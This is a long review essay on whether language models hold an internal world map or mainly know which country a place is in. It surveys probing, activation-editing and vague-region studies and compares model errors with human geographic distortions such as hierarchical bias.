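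Models can also get directions right or wrong by treating them purely as words. *TurnBack* (2025), which tests whether models can reverse a walking route, found that they tended to swap "left" for "right" and "southeast" for "northwest" without using the street layout. In a preliminary set of 200 questions, they did well on landmarks that people often write about, but much worse on directions and coordinate calculations.

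Researchers could use the databases behind these tests to look for human distortions directly. *GPSBench* draws on a list of more than 32,000 cities with their coordinates and countries. From this list, researchers could compute each country's average latitude and select pairs like Portland and Toronto, where the averages give the wrong order. They could then match these with pairs that are just as close in latitude but where the averages give the right order. If the model only had to say which city is farther north, neither the curvature of the earth nor a preference for "northwest" could affect its answers. People could answer the same questions.

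## Do models hold a map of the world internally, or mainly know which country a place is in?

GPT-4.1 compared Toronto and Portland correctly when the prompt gave their coordinates, so its mistakes with names alone probably come from how it represents the named cities internally. Linear probes are one way to examine those representations. If a probe can read accurate coordinates from the activations, the model may hold something like a map, on which Toronto has its own position. But a probe could also do well if the activations encoded little more than the fact that Toronto is in Canada, and a model with only that information would almost certainly show hierarchical bias.

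### A world map from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2. They collected the names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places, mostly from Wikipedia and public records. They ran each name through the model and saved the activations at its last token in every layer. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on held-out names.

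| Places | Names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 13 billion | R², 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which may mean that the model computes a place's location while processing its name. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference. A more flexible, nonlinear probe scored hardly any better, which suggests that a weighted sum captures most of the location information. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model had the basic ingredients of a world model.

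They also raised the main objection to this themselves. Suppose the activations contain a separate signal for each country. A probe could then predict latitude with

predicted latitude = 50 × (in Canada) + 38 × (in the United States) + 42 × (in Italy) + …

where each bracket is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 if it isn't. The predictions would look like a world map, but the geography would be in the weights, which the probe gets from the researchers' list of true coordinates. The model itself would only know countries.

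To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country, American state or New York borough at a time when fitting the probe. They scored each prediction by its proximity error, the share of all places that the probe puts closer to the true location than the place being scored. Guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out a country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out a state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188. Leaving out a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than guessing.

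The probes tended to place a missing country in roughly the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but not at its actual position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because the model might also have signals for larger regions. A probe that had learned a weight for "North America" from places in the United States and Mexico would put Canada in roughly the right part of the world without any information about its latitude.

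### How far a country label goes

Barenholtz repeated the world test with the same names and division into fitting and test sets. He compared two language models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and a smaller Pythia model, with GloVe, a set of static word embeddings computed from Wikipedia and news text. For names of several words, he averaged the words' embeddings. His country-only predictor gives each place the average coordinates of the fitting-set places in its true country.

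The table gives latitude first and longitude second. The last two columns show the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each continent's or country's average from both.

| Source of the prediction | R² | Correlation within continents | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
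| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country only | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 |

The country-only predictor has a higher R² than any probe that Gurnee and Tegmark published, including those for the 70-billion-parameter model. It does so well because 96 percent of the variation in latitude on this list, and 97 percent of the variation in longitude, is between countries. Yet it would get every question like the one about Portland and Toronto wrong.

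Llama-2 does much better than GloVe, but most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Within countries, its predictions account for only about 12 percent of the variation in latitude (a correlation of 0.35) and about 5 percent of the variation in longitude.

When Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions for Llama-2 with the mean prediction for all places in the same country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences between predictions within a country contained some information, but so much noise that removing them improved the score.

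GloVe gives every Portland the same list of numbers, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed list for each Wikipedia article. With these, R² was 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as for Pythia. Llama-2 was still much more precise, with a median error of 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 kilometres for Wikipedia2Vec. This comparison favours Wikipedia2Vec, because Barenholtz specified which place each name meant for Wikipedia2Vec but not for Llama-2.

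Barenholtz also examined what information a probe on GloVe could use. Names of places farther east are more similar to words in British spelling, such as "organising", and names of places farther west are more similar to words like "ucla" and "purdue". He then removed the part of the embeddings associated with a group of words and refitted the probe. Removing country names lowered the R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as removing random words. Removing words for the cardinal directions had no more effect than removing random words, so the probe seems to have relied more on information about countries than on words like "north" and "south".

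### Evidence of order within countries

The low correlations within countries understate how much information about location Llama-2's activations contain. Barenholtz used a regression to remove everything in the activations that he could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. Its R² was about zero, as expected, because the regression had removed the information that distinguishes Norway from Nigeria. But within countries, its predictions correlated with true position at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe, and accounted for nearly 30 percent of the variation.

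The original probe probably did worse because the regression minimizes total error, and almost all the variation is between countries. A weight that helps to separate Norway from Nigeria will stay in the fit even if it scrambles the towns within Norway. Without the country information, the new probe can fit only the variation within countries.

Some of this order comes from simple word associations. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size left them almost unchanged. Another part may come from the place names. About a quarter of the names on the world list originally included a state or province, and Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote them in forms like "Iowa's Dallas County". A model that encoded roughly where each state is could put many American places in order without any information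 about individual counties. Repeating the analysis with state as well as country removed would help test this.

The evidence for a map is weaker when whole continents are left out. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, and every representation he tested predicted the missing coordinates worse than guessing their average. R² for Llama-2 was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Its typical error for European latitudes was 34 degrees, roughly the distance from Rome to Lagos. If the model had one latitude scale for the whole world and the probe had found it, the scale should have worked for Europe too.

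But this is a severe test. With the Americas left out, for example, the probe has to predict longitudes far outside the range it was fitted to. The regression also doesn't favor a worldwide scale over country signals if both fit the other four continents equally well. So the probe did not find a common scale, but the model could still have one.

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that the model may represent a place by its nearest reference points at several levels, such as continent, country and city. This fits Barenholtz's results fairly well if the model has many reliable reference points for countries and fewer within them. Knowing which country a place is in would then be the coarse part of the model's map rather than an alternative to having one.

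Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how coordinates could become readable without any country signals. They assume that how often two names occur together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y) × C(distance between x and y)

They prove that, under this kind of symmetry, word embeddings vary in smooth waves along the underlying scale. The longest waves change gradually from one end to the other, so a linear probe can combine them to recover a word's position on the scale. The theory closely matches embeddings of months and historical years in both simple word models and large language models.

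But places, unlike months and years, are divided by national borders. If American writers mention Seattle far more often with Portland than with Vancouver, even though Vancouver is slightly closer, the symmetry fails and the embeddings should show something like border bias.

### What the spelling gives away

The spelling of a place name can hint at its location, as "-ac" does in France. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well spelling alone predicts location. He represented each name on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists only by its runs of two to four characters, and fitted several kinds of predictor to the true coordinates.

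Spelling alone gave an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York. For the world and the United States, that is between half and two-thirds of the raw scores from Llama-2. Garg then calculated how much of the remaining variation the model's activations accounted for:

share of the remainder = (probe R² − spelling R²) ÷ (1 − spelling R²)

For the world list and the largest model, this is (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.77. Across the two lists and two model sizes, the share was between 63 and 77 percent. Llama-2 therefore encodes much more about these places than can be inferred from their spelling. The extra information could still be mostly about countries. The spelling of "Toronto" doesn't show that it is in Canada, so a model that encoded only the city's country would do better than a prediction from spelling.

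The spelling baseline explains the whole result for New York City. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.22 is below the baseline, and the 70-billion-parameter model's 0.36 is within the baseline's margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, but the larger model may score higher here because it makes better use of the boroughs and numbers in many of the names.

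More recent models also seem to know little about locations within cities. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, asked three open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Without further training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and Google's Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly better. The test may be a little unfair to the models, because the random descriptions were already in the style of Airbnb listings.

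Chu and colleagues then trained the models on part of each city. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of places in the training data. Models that received locations as a smooth numerical code, in which nearby places have similar values, did better in districts left out of training. So a model can learn facts about many locations without being able to infer what is in the areas between them.

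### A globe and a circle of longitude

On a flat map, Alaska and eastern Siberia are at opposite edges. In a post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, tried to recover a globe instead. He used Llama-3-8B and Gurnee and Tegmark's places, and had the probe predict three coordinates calculated from latitude φ and longitude λ:

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

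On average, the predictions were 535 miles from the true location, measured in a straight line through the earth.

This shows that the activations contain more than two numbers for latitude and longitude, because a weighted sum of those two can't produce a globe's curved coordinates. But signals for each place's country would explain the result just as well. A probe can give each country three weights as easily as two, and would fit an upside-down globe equally well. The analysis also excluded about 7,000 places for which the model named the wrong country, leaving only places whose country it named correctly. One commenter objected that much simpler models would probably give a similar result, citing Louwerse and Zwaan's work on word statistics.

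Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for a circular representation of longitude in a Google model that turns any text into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. Without fitting a probe, they subtracted the embeddings of places near one end of the latitude or longitude range from those of places near the other, then ranked other places along the resulting line. For a set of famous sites, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94.

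They divided the world's most-viewed cities into three stretches to test whether the order continued across the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west. The correlation was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.93 from Tokyo to Manhattan. The Pacific result is suggestive, as they say, but the text for each city also included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States". Most of the way from Tokyo to North America is ocean, so the country names alone would put many of the cities in the right order. Good ordering within each stretch also doesn't show that the three stretches join into one circle.

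Their method also put the Statue of Liberty far from New York. They suggest this may be because the statue has many replicas, or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. If the common words caused the error, the embedding reflects the name more than the place.

Probes can also recover locations from photographs. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* that the larger models trained on both images and text averaged an R² above 0.4 across different kinds of picture, while most models trained on images alone scored below 0.3. For landmarks, one model reached 0.88 when the prompt asked for the coordinates. Text seems to help a good deal, as a model with 600 million parameters trained on captioned images did better than one with 7 billion trained on the same images without captions. Probes could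 locate pictures of signs and writing only when the model had been trained with text, perhaps because it recognised the language and so the likely country.

### Changing the location inside the model

None of these probes shows that a model uses the location when it answers. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of this in individual neurons and found some whose activity followed the latitude or longitude of places quite closely, although nobody had trained them to. They called these space neurons.

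They then ran the model on Wikipedia articles with one neuron fixed at zero, and looked for the passages where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, the ten worst-affected passages were all about climate, and most required the model to predict a code from the Köppen climate classification. For another, the correct next word in five of the ten was "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the oldest cities on the continent. The model evidently uses these neurons to predict facts about regions. It could encode that a town has a tropical climate, or is in Europe, without encoding the town's coordinates.

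Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, altered the location more directly in GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted a probe for coordinates, then adjusted the activations for a city's name so that the probe's reading moved towards or away from the true location. The model then had to complete a sentence with the city's country. Its accuracy fell to almost zero when the reading moved away from the true location, and rose by only about 0.2 percentage points when the reading moved closer. Chen and colleagues think the model was already near its best.

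The large drop could also come from general damage to the activations. The procedure pushed them further and further from the truth, and may have made them unlike anything the model normally handles. Random changes had no such effect in a related experiment, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A more specific test moved the model's internal representation of Tokyo towards that of Buenos Aires. Chen and colleagues had trained a separate classifier to identify the country from the model's last layer. After the move, the classifier gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan, China and South Korea. This pattern is hard to explain as damage from the edit, but the scores changed too little to alter the classifier's answer.

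All of these experiments measured only the country. If the probe had found a set of country signals, changing them would have produced the same results as moving a point on a map. To tell the two apart, researchers could shift Toronto's position in the model by a few degrees while keeping it in Canada, then ask the model whether Toronto is north of Portland.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out another limit, that Chen and colleagues tested only how well the activations corresponded to the real layout of the world. The same method would work with a distorted layout. Researchers could take the positions people give for cities and test whether moving the activations towards those positions disrupts the model less than equally large moves in other directions.

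Methods already exist for changing one fact about a city at a time. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for these methods, treats a city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude as separate attributes. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, tested country, continent and language, and found that methods could generally locate these in the activations and change one without changing the others. If this also works for latitude, researchers could change Toronto's country to the United States in the model's activations without changing its latitude, then test whether the model still puts it north of Portland.

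Other interventions concern space described in the prompt, so they show how models handle spatial relations but not how they store geography. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers found three directions in a model's activations that corresponded to the positions of objects in a scene. By adding to these, they made the model answer with the spatial direction they had chosen 74.3 percent of the time. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that changing the middle layers reliably altered answers to spatial puzzles, but the information was "fragmented, and weakly integrated into decision-making". Probe R² on these puzzles reached only about 0.4.

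De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, used the names of 249 British towns and cities. They took a sentence that put a town, for example, "two hundred miles from" another city, and replaced its activations with those from a sentence that put the town "near" that city. The model's next-word predictions became more like those for "near", especially when the original distance was in the hundreds of miles, so the model was using the stated distance at least to some extent. The results are preliminary, and the replacement was imprecise because the phrases differed in length.

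### From country knowledge to hierarchical bias

If a model estimates a city's latitude mostly from its country, hierarchical bias follows almost automatically. "Toronto" activates a strong signal for Canada and a weaker, noisier one for southern Canada. "Portland" activates a strong signal for the United States and a weaker one for the Pacific Northwest. When the model compares the two cities, the difference between the countries outweighs the regional signals, and the model wrongly places Toronto farther north. This would be a shared-structure error, common when two cities' north-south order is the reverse of their countries' and rare otherwise.

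Barenholtz didn't test whether errors point towards the centre of the country, but his published figures allow a rough estimate. Let e be how far a place lies north of its country's average latitude, and d how far its predicted latitude lies north of the country's mean prediction. The squared error within countries is the average of (d − e)². Replacing each prediction with the country's mean makes d zero, so the squared error becomes the average of e².

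If the total variation in latitude is 1, the average of e² is 0.04. The replacement reduced the squared error by 0.05, so the average of (d − e)² must have been about 0.09. Since d and e have a correlation of 0.35, d must have a spread of about 0.30, compared with 0.20 for e. The predictions are therefore more scattered within countries than the places themselves. On average, though,

expected d = 0.35 × (0.30 ÷ 0.20) × e ≈ 0.5e

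So if a place is 10 degrees north of its country's average, the probe typically puts it only about 5 degrees north. For longitude, the figure is about 4 degrees. People's estimates are pulled towards a category's average in a similar way. With the illustrative averages of 50 degrees for Canada and 38 for the United States, the probe would be expected to put Toronto at about 47 degrees and Portland at about 42, which wrongly puts Toronto farther north. But its predictions are scattered enough that it could get any one pair right.

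The pull may come from the probe rather than the model. Any regression fitted to imperfect clues draws its predictions towards an average, because that keeps the squared error low. Barenholtz's second probe also showed that the activations contain more detail about positions within countries than the first probe used, and the model might use that detail when it answers. It might instead reproduce a latitude memorised from a table, without using any of this information.

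For these reasons, hierarchical bias is so far only a prediction from the probing results. No published study seems to have checked whether probes put pairs like Portland and Toronto in the wrong order, or whether a probe gets the same pairs wrong as the model does in its answers. Llama-2 would be an obvious place to start, since it failed the Toronto question every time and researchers have already probed it for coordinates.

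The closest thing to a test of the direction of errors is *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), in which researchers repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the coordinates of one landmark in Innsbruck. On average, the answers were about 214 metres too far north and 39 metres too far east. The scatter was much smaller than that once the researchers discarded outlying answers or corrected for the bias. After looking at the surrounding area, they suggested that more prominent landmarks were pulling the estimates towards them. This resembles the lopsided distances that people report around landmarks, but a single example explained after the fact is very weak evidence.

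Probes could also test for the other human distortions. For border bias, researchers could check whether the probe places equally distant pairs of cities farther apart when a border separates them. A test for alignment bias would be more informative, because accurate knowledge of countries could not explain a probe that placed European cities too far south as a group. Each comparison should include GloVe and the spelling baseline, since an error that also appears there can be explained without a map inside the model.

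## Do models share people's vague regions, typical places and sense of "near"?

Barenholtz's country-only predictor relies on official borders, but many of the regions that people reason with, such as the Levant and the Bible Belt, have none. Geographers call these vague cognitive regions. People agree about the core of such a region and disagree more towards its edges. People's estimates of cities' positions shift towards these regions. Friedman and Brown inferred people's private regions from their errors in estimating latitude, and a model whose estimates shifted towards different regions should make different errors.

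They are also a useful test of where a model got its geography. A model could learn Toronto's location from a table of coordinates, but no table lists the towns in the Bible Belt or the flats "near" a station. If a model sets the same boundaries as people, it probably learned them from people's writing, although a region like the Alps also follows physical features that any accurate source would show. Such a match would mean that the model had learned the categories that lead to people's errors. The match itself wouldn't be an inherited error, because these boundaries have no correct answer.

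### Northern and Southern California

The best human baseline comes from Montello, Friedman and Phillips (2014), in *Vague cognitive regions in geography and geographic information science*. People drew the boundary between Northern and Southern California in one study, and in another they rated how "northern" or "southern" each cell of a fine grid over the state was. According to Gao, Janowicz and colleagues (2017), in *A data-synthesis-driven method for detecting and extracting vague cognitive regions*, the boundary was wider in some places than in others, and the cells rated most "northern" or "southern" were well short of the state's northern and southern ends. People's judgments of which region a place belonged to depended on attitude as well as latitude.

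Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, gave three models a similar task. They covered California with 20-kilometre squares, gave each model the latitude and longitude of each square's centre, and asked whether that point was in the north or the south. In a second prompt, they asked for a score between 0 and 1. They did the same for the Alps, Kashmir and the Sahara, but asked whether each point was inside the region.

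They measured agreement between models mainly with the Jaccard index, which is the number of squares that both models put in a region divided by the number that at least one does. They compared the scores using an ordinary correlation. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left Gemini out of the Sahara test because of cost.

| Region | Squares | Jaccard index, pairs of models | Correlation of scores |
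|---|---|---|---|
| Northern and Southern California | 1,674 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Alps | 7,946 | 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Kashmir | 1,822 | 0.23 to 0.64 | 0.14 to 0.47 |
| Sahara | 52,753 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Karimi and colleagues attribute the high agreement on California to how often it comes up in English-language text and media. That may be part of the reason, but the task was also easier. The prompt supplied the latitude, so a model could split the state without knowing anything about Californian culture. If two models each split it along a straight east-west line, one assigning 55 percent of the squares to the north and the other 65 percent, their Jaccard index for the north would be 55/65, or 0.85.

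The choice of squares affects the results for the other regions too. The Alpine test covered all of France, Germany and Italy, so it included many squares, such as those in Brittany, that are obviously not in the Alps. Agreement on these alone would produce a fairly high correlation. The Kashmir test stopped 100 kilometres beyond the region, so it had far fewer easy squares. The Sahara result is harder to explain by the choice of squares, because that test ran as far south as Liberia, yet both models accepted fewer than a quarter of the squares that at least one of them accepted.

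DeepSeek-V3 produced broken, blocky shapes in every region, not only in Kashmir. This looks more like a learning artifact in how it handles coordinates than an unusual placement of Kashmir.

California is also the only region for which Karimi and colleagues had human data. They averaged the three models' scores, converted them to the survey's seven-point scale and printed the two maps side by side, but reported no correlation. An overall correlation might not help much, because a model that only converted latitude into a score would match people across most of the state. The squares near the Oregon border are more informative, because people rated them as less typically northern than places farther south. DeepSeek-V3 gave middling scores to the north-east of the state, which Karimi and colleagues read as uncertainty, but it could also be a weak form of the human pattern.

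### Chicago neighbourhoods and Central Ohio

Chicago offers a much larger human sample. In *Comparisons of Chicago Neighborhood Boundaries from Crowdsourced Resident Drawings*, Bae, Wileden and Talen (2024) collected more than 5,000 drawings of neighbourhoods from residents. Lin (2026), in *Large Language Models for Understanding Spatial Experience?*, compares 4,529 such drawings, covering 127 neighbourhood names, with boundaries from GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model each name, asked it to list the street addresses at the neighbourhood's corners, and then placed those addresses on a map.

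For most neighbourhoods, the agreement between GPT-4o and the residents was above 50 percent. This is modest, but residents also disagree with one another, so the fairest comparison would be with how well one resident's drawing matches another's. The format probably lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, because a single bad address can put a corner in the wrong part of the city. But GPT-4o may have been able to copy an official map, since Chicago has 77 official community areas and many share their names with neighbourhoods.

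GPT-4o's boundaries were less likely than the residents' to cover areas with low population density and areas with larger shares of non-White and Hispanic residents. The residents who drew the boundaries roughly matched the city's population, so an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain the difference. Lin suggests that the difference comes from the training data or from gaps in the model's geographic knowledge.

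The second comparison concerns Central Ohio. In an earlier survey, 232 people said whether each of 67 Ohio cities was in it. Lin put the question to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older models, 232 times each, and sorted every city into "in", "not in" or "indeterminate" for people and for models. Precision is the share of a model's labels that match people's, and recall is the share of people's labels that the model reproduces. Both were above 0.8, as was F1, which combines them:

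F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The 67 cities came from all over Ohio, and some, such as Cleveland, are easy to exclude from the region, so even a score of 0.8 may not require a subtle sense of where the region lies. A simple rule based on distance from Columbus, in the middle of the state, might do about as well. As with the country-only predictor for probes, the models would have to beat that rule before their success could count as evidence of a humanlike region.

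People also disagreed far more than the models did, even about Bexley, a suburb surrounded by Columbus. The models gave nearly the same answer every time. Lin treats this as a loss of human diversity, but asking one model 232 times is more like asking one person 232 times than surveying 232 people, and one person would probably be consistent too. A more telling result is that instructions to answer as a newcomer or a long-term resident made no noticeable difference. Lin notes that such experience affects people's spatial judgments, so the models' answers seem to reflect a single standard view of Central Ohio.

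### Typical places and typical cities

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, and well-known examples can act as reference points, as campus landmarks did for students at Arizona State. If a model rates the same examples as best, its distance estimates might be asymmetric in the same way.

In *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?*, Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to list examples of 297 geographic categories, a task from cognitive psychology called category production. The same places kept appearing across models and categories, even when the researchers changed the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is. The models therefore share stock examples, but they also learn from much the same text, and the study doesn't compare their lists with people's.

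In *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models descriptions of 2,000 real urban centres without their names. Each description usually covered a single feature, such as the population or the share of built-up land. The models rated from 1 to 7 how typical each place described was of what people mean by a city. Big, built-up and well-equipped places scored highest. When the researchers combined the ratings and restored the names, Philadelphia and San Antonio ranked highest, and Tataouine in Tunisia was among the lowest.

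The resulting "default city" has about 500,000 residents, compared with a global median of 110,000. Liu and colleagues took the median population of the fifth of places that a model rated most typical. If a model simply rated every larger place as more typical, that fifth would contain the largest places, and its median would be the 90th percentile of population, which is also half a million. The figure therefore doesn't show that the models rate cities of that size as the most typical.

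The ratings also favoured Europe and Northern America over other regions, mostly because of the kinds of city found there. On the features other than size that the researchers could measure reliably, European places ranked 14.1 percentage points above the global midpoint. After adjusting for population, built-up area, density and human development, this advantage fell to 4.2 points. Northern America's advantage fell from 10.3 points to slightly below zero.

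Again, no people did the task. People might well agree that a large city is a better example of a city than a town of 110,000. When Liu and colleagues asked the models which places were desirable, the answers often closely matched those about which places were typical, so "typical" may partly have meant "good". A model could learn to link the two from travel writing and news, or from the way companies train chatbots to give agreeable answers.

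### How far "near" reaches in London

There is better evidence about how people use distance words in writing than about how models compare with them. Shingleton and Basiri (2025), in *How close is "close"?*, used a Llama model to pick out every named place that hosts described as near their property in 20,000 London Airbnb listings. The study did not test the model's own sense of distance. On 100 listings that people had checked, about 89 percent of the places the model picked out were correct, after the researchers removed names that weren't in the text.

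They then looked at the 109 places that at least 50 listings mentioned. For each one, they measured how widely the "nearby" properties were scattered:

standard distance = √(average squared distance of the properties from their midpoint)

More than 96 percent of the places had a standard distance of over a kilometre, and some had one of several kilometres. Standard distances were larger for National Rail stations than for Underground stations, and generally larger for stations with more lines or more passengers. The properties also tended to lie along the railway lines. Flats that hosts called near Baker Street, on the western side of central London, spread out to the west. Ease of travel, measured by a public transport score, explained only 35 percent of the variation in standard distance among stations and 23 percent among other places. Wimbledon and Richmond have large standard distances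 but few lines, probably because hosts meant the districts and not the stations.

Hosts want to fill their rooms, and "near King's Cross" sells better than the name of a quiet street three kilometres away, so they probably use "near" more loosely in listings than people do in conversation. A model that took "near" literally in these listings could place ordinary streets too close to famous stations, which resembles the landmark effect on the Arizona campus. The error would be inherited, because the writers themselves simplified. Researchers could test for it by asking a model for the distances from King's Cross to streets that hosts often call near it, and comparing the answers with those for equally distant streets that hosts don't describe that way.

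### A threshold for "close" that moves with the question

*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) measured what eight small open models count as close, using pairs of electoral wards in English cities. Its answer key counted a pair as close if the wards were within 47.76 kilometres of each other, a distance the paper describes as the mean in one passage and the median in another. The models weren't given this number.

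To find each model's own threshold, the researchers plotted the distances of the pairs it labelled close and the pairs it labelled far, then took the distance where the two curves cross. The table also gives each model's accuracy under the original cut-off, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Yes/no threshold (km) | Yes/no accuracy | Multiple-choice threshold (km) | Multiple-choice accuracy |
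|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 62% | 43.2 | 38% |
| Ministral-8B | 20.9 | 51% | 44.0 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 20.8 | 51% | 56.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 19.7 | 50% | 28.1 | 45% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.4 | 50% | 45.1 | 34% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.5 | 50% | 44.4 | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 55% | 43.7 | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.7 | 54% | 44.9 | 35% |

With yes/no questions, most of the models seem to use "close" much more strictly than the answer key. Radouane and colleagues suggest that they learned this from their training text. This is plausible, since few people in Manchester would call a ward 40 kilometres away close. But the accuracy figures suggest that many of the thresholds mean little. Even when scored against the original cut-off of 47.76 kilometres, a model that drew the line at 20 kilometres would beat guessing, because it would be right about pairs within 20 kilometres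 and pairs beyond the cut-off. Llama does beat guessing, but the Mistral family barely does, so those models may just say "far" a lot, whatever the distance.

When the question became "which of these three wards is close to Y?", six of the eight thresholds moved to within about a tenth of the answer key's. Radouane and colleagues think that the three options act as anchors for the model's judgment. There is a simpler explanation in how they built the questions. In a "close" question, the right option is within 47.76 kilometres and both wrong ones are beyond it. In a "far" question, it is the other way round. Let a be the share of questions that the model gets right, g the distribution of distances for options within the cut-off, and h the distribution for options beyond it. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, then

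distances it calls close = a × g + (1 − a) × h

distances it calls far = (1 − a) × g + a × h

difference = (2a − 1) × (g − h)

Since g lies entirely below 47.76 kilometres and h entirely above, the difference changes sign there. The curves therefore cross at the answer key's cut-off even if the model picks options at random, though smoothing could shift the crossing by a few kilometres. But if a model is right about half the time, 2a − 1 is close to zero, so the curves nearly coincide and can cross almost anywhere. The two models with unusual thresholds, at 28.1 and 56.4 kilometres, are the two with accuracy nearest to 50 percent.

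So the shift with format is probably a scoring artifact, and we can't tell from the multiple-choice thresholds what the models mean by "close". The yes/no results are more useful, but mainly for Llama. Giving the models the measured distances and even the definition of the threshold did not improve their answers, which makes it doubtful that the smaller models were applying any consistent idea of closeness.

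Radouane and colleagues repeated the test on American places, with a cut-off of about 1,637 kilometres, and found thresholds from 345 to 1,824 kilometres. People also count longer distances as "close" when the area under discussion is larger. However, a threshold has to fall within the range of distances in the questions, so even a model that ignored distance would appear to have a larger threshold in America. The researchers had no human answers for either country.

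People themselves may not have a steady threshold for what counts as far. In *Conceptual Vagueness in Human and LLM Representations* (Wang, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026), informed readers sorted articles about migration into "long-distance" and "short-distance", though the articles usually contained neither word. The readers agreed only moderately with one another, and the language models' answers varied about as much. A model can therefore disagree with one reader about what is far and still be as humanlike as another reader.

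### Memory, writing or media coverage

A model's regions could match people's without coming from their memories, because the model learned from text, which reflects what people chose to write about as well as what they remember. California is the best place to separate these two influences because researchers have both survey and online data there. Gao and colleagues mapped Northern and Southern California from large amounts of online data and found a significant positive correlation with the 2014 survey, along with some differences. Researchers could check whether a model's regions are closer to the survey or to the online data where the two disagree. The test would need some care, because Karimi and colleagues suspect that the studies themselves were in the models' training data.

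For typical places, media coverage seems the more likely source. The Memphis students' guesses at city populations followed how often newspapers mentioned each city, and a model's stock examples could arise the same way. If so, people and models would share these examples because both had been repeatedly exposed to the same famous places, without either needing to copy the other's judgment.

The people who write the most have the most influence on what a model learns. Airbnb hosts describe London to visitors, and Shingleton and Basiri note that Airbnb's users tend to be younger, richer and better educated than other people. Long-term residents of the same streets may use "near" differently. Kerche, Zook and Graham sent ChatGPT 20.3 million queries about countries, cities and neighbourhoods, and trace the biases they found to a long history of uneven data and to design choices. They argue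 that such bias is intrinsic to generative AI and not a fault that developers can correct. The Chicago result is narrower but easier to interpret, because it compares the model with Chicago residents and identifies communities that the model tends to leave out.

Prompting in different languages could also show whose view of a region a model has learned. The Kashmir study used only English prompts, although people in India, Pakistan and China write about the region in other languages and within competing political accounts. Karimi and colleagues recommend repeating the work in several languages. If the size of a model's Kashmir differed between Hindi and Urdu prompts but the size of its Alps did not, coordinates would be unlikely to explain the difference. It would suggest that the model had learned different views of Kashmir from Hindi and Urdu writers.

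## Which geographic errors of models have no counterpart in people?

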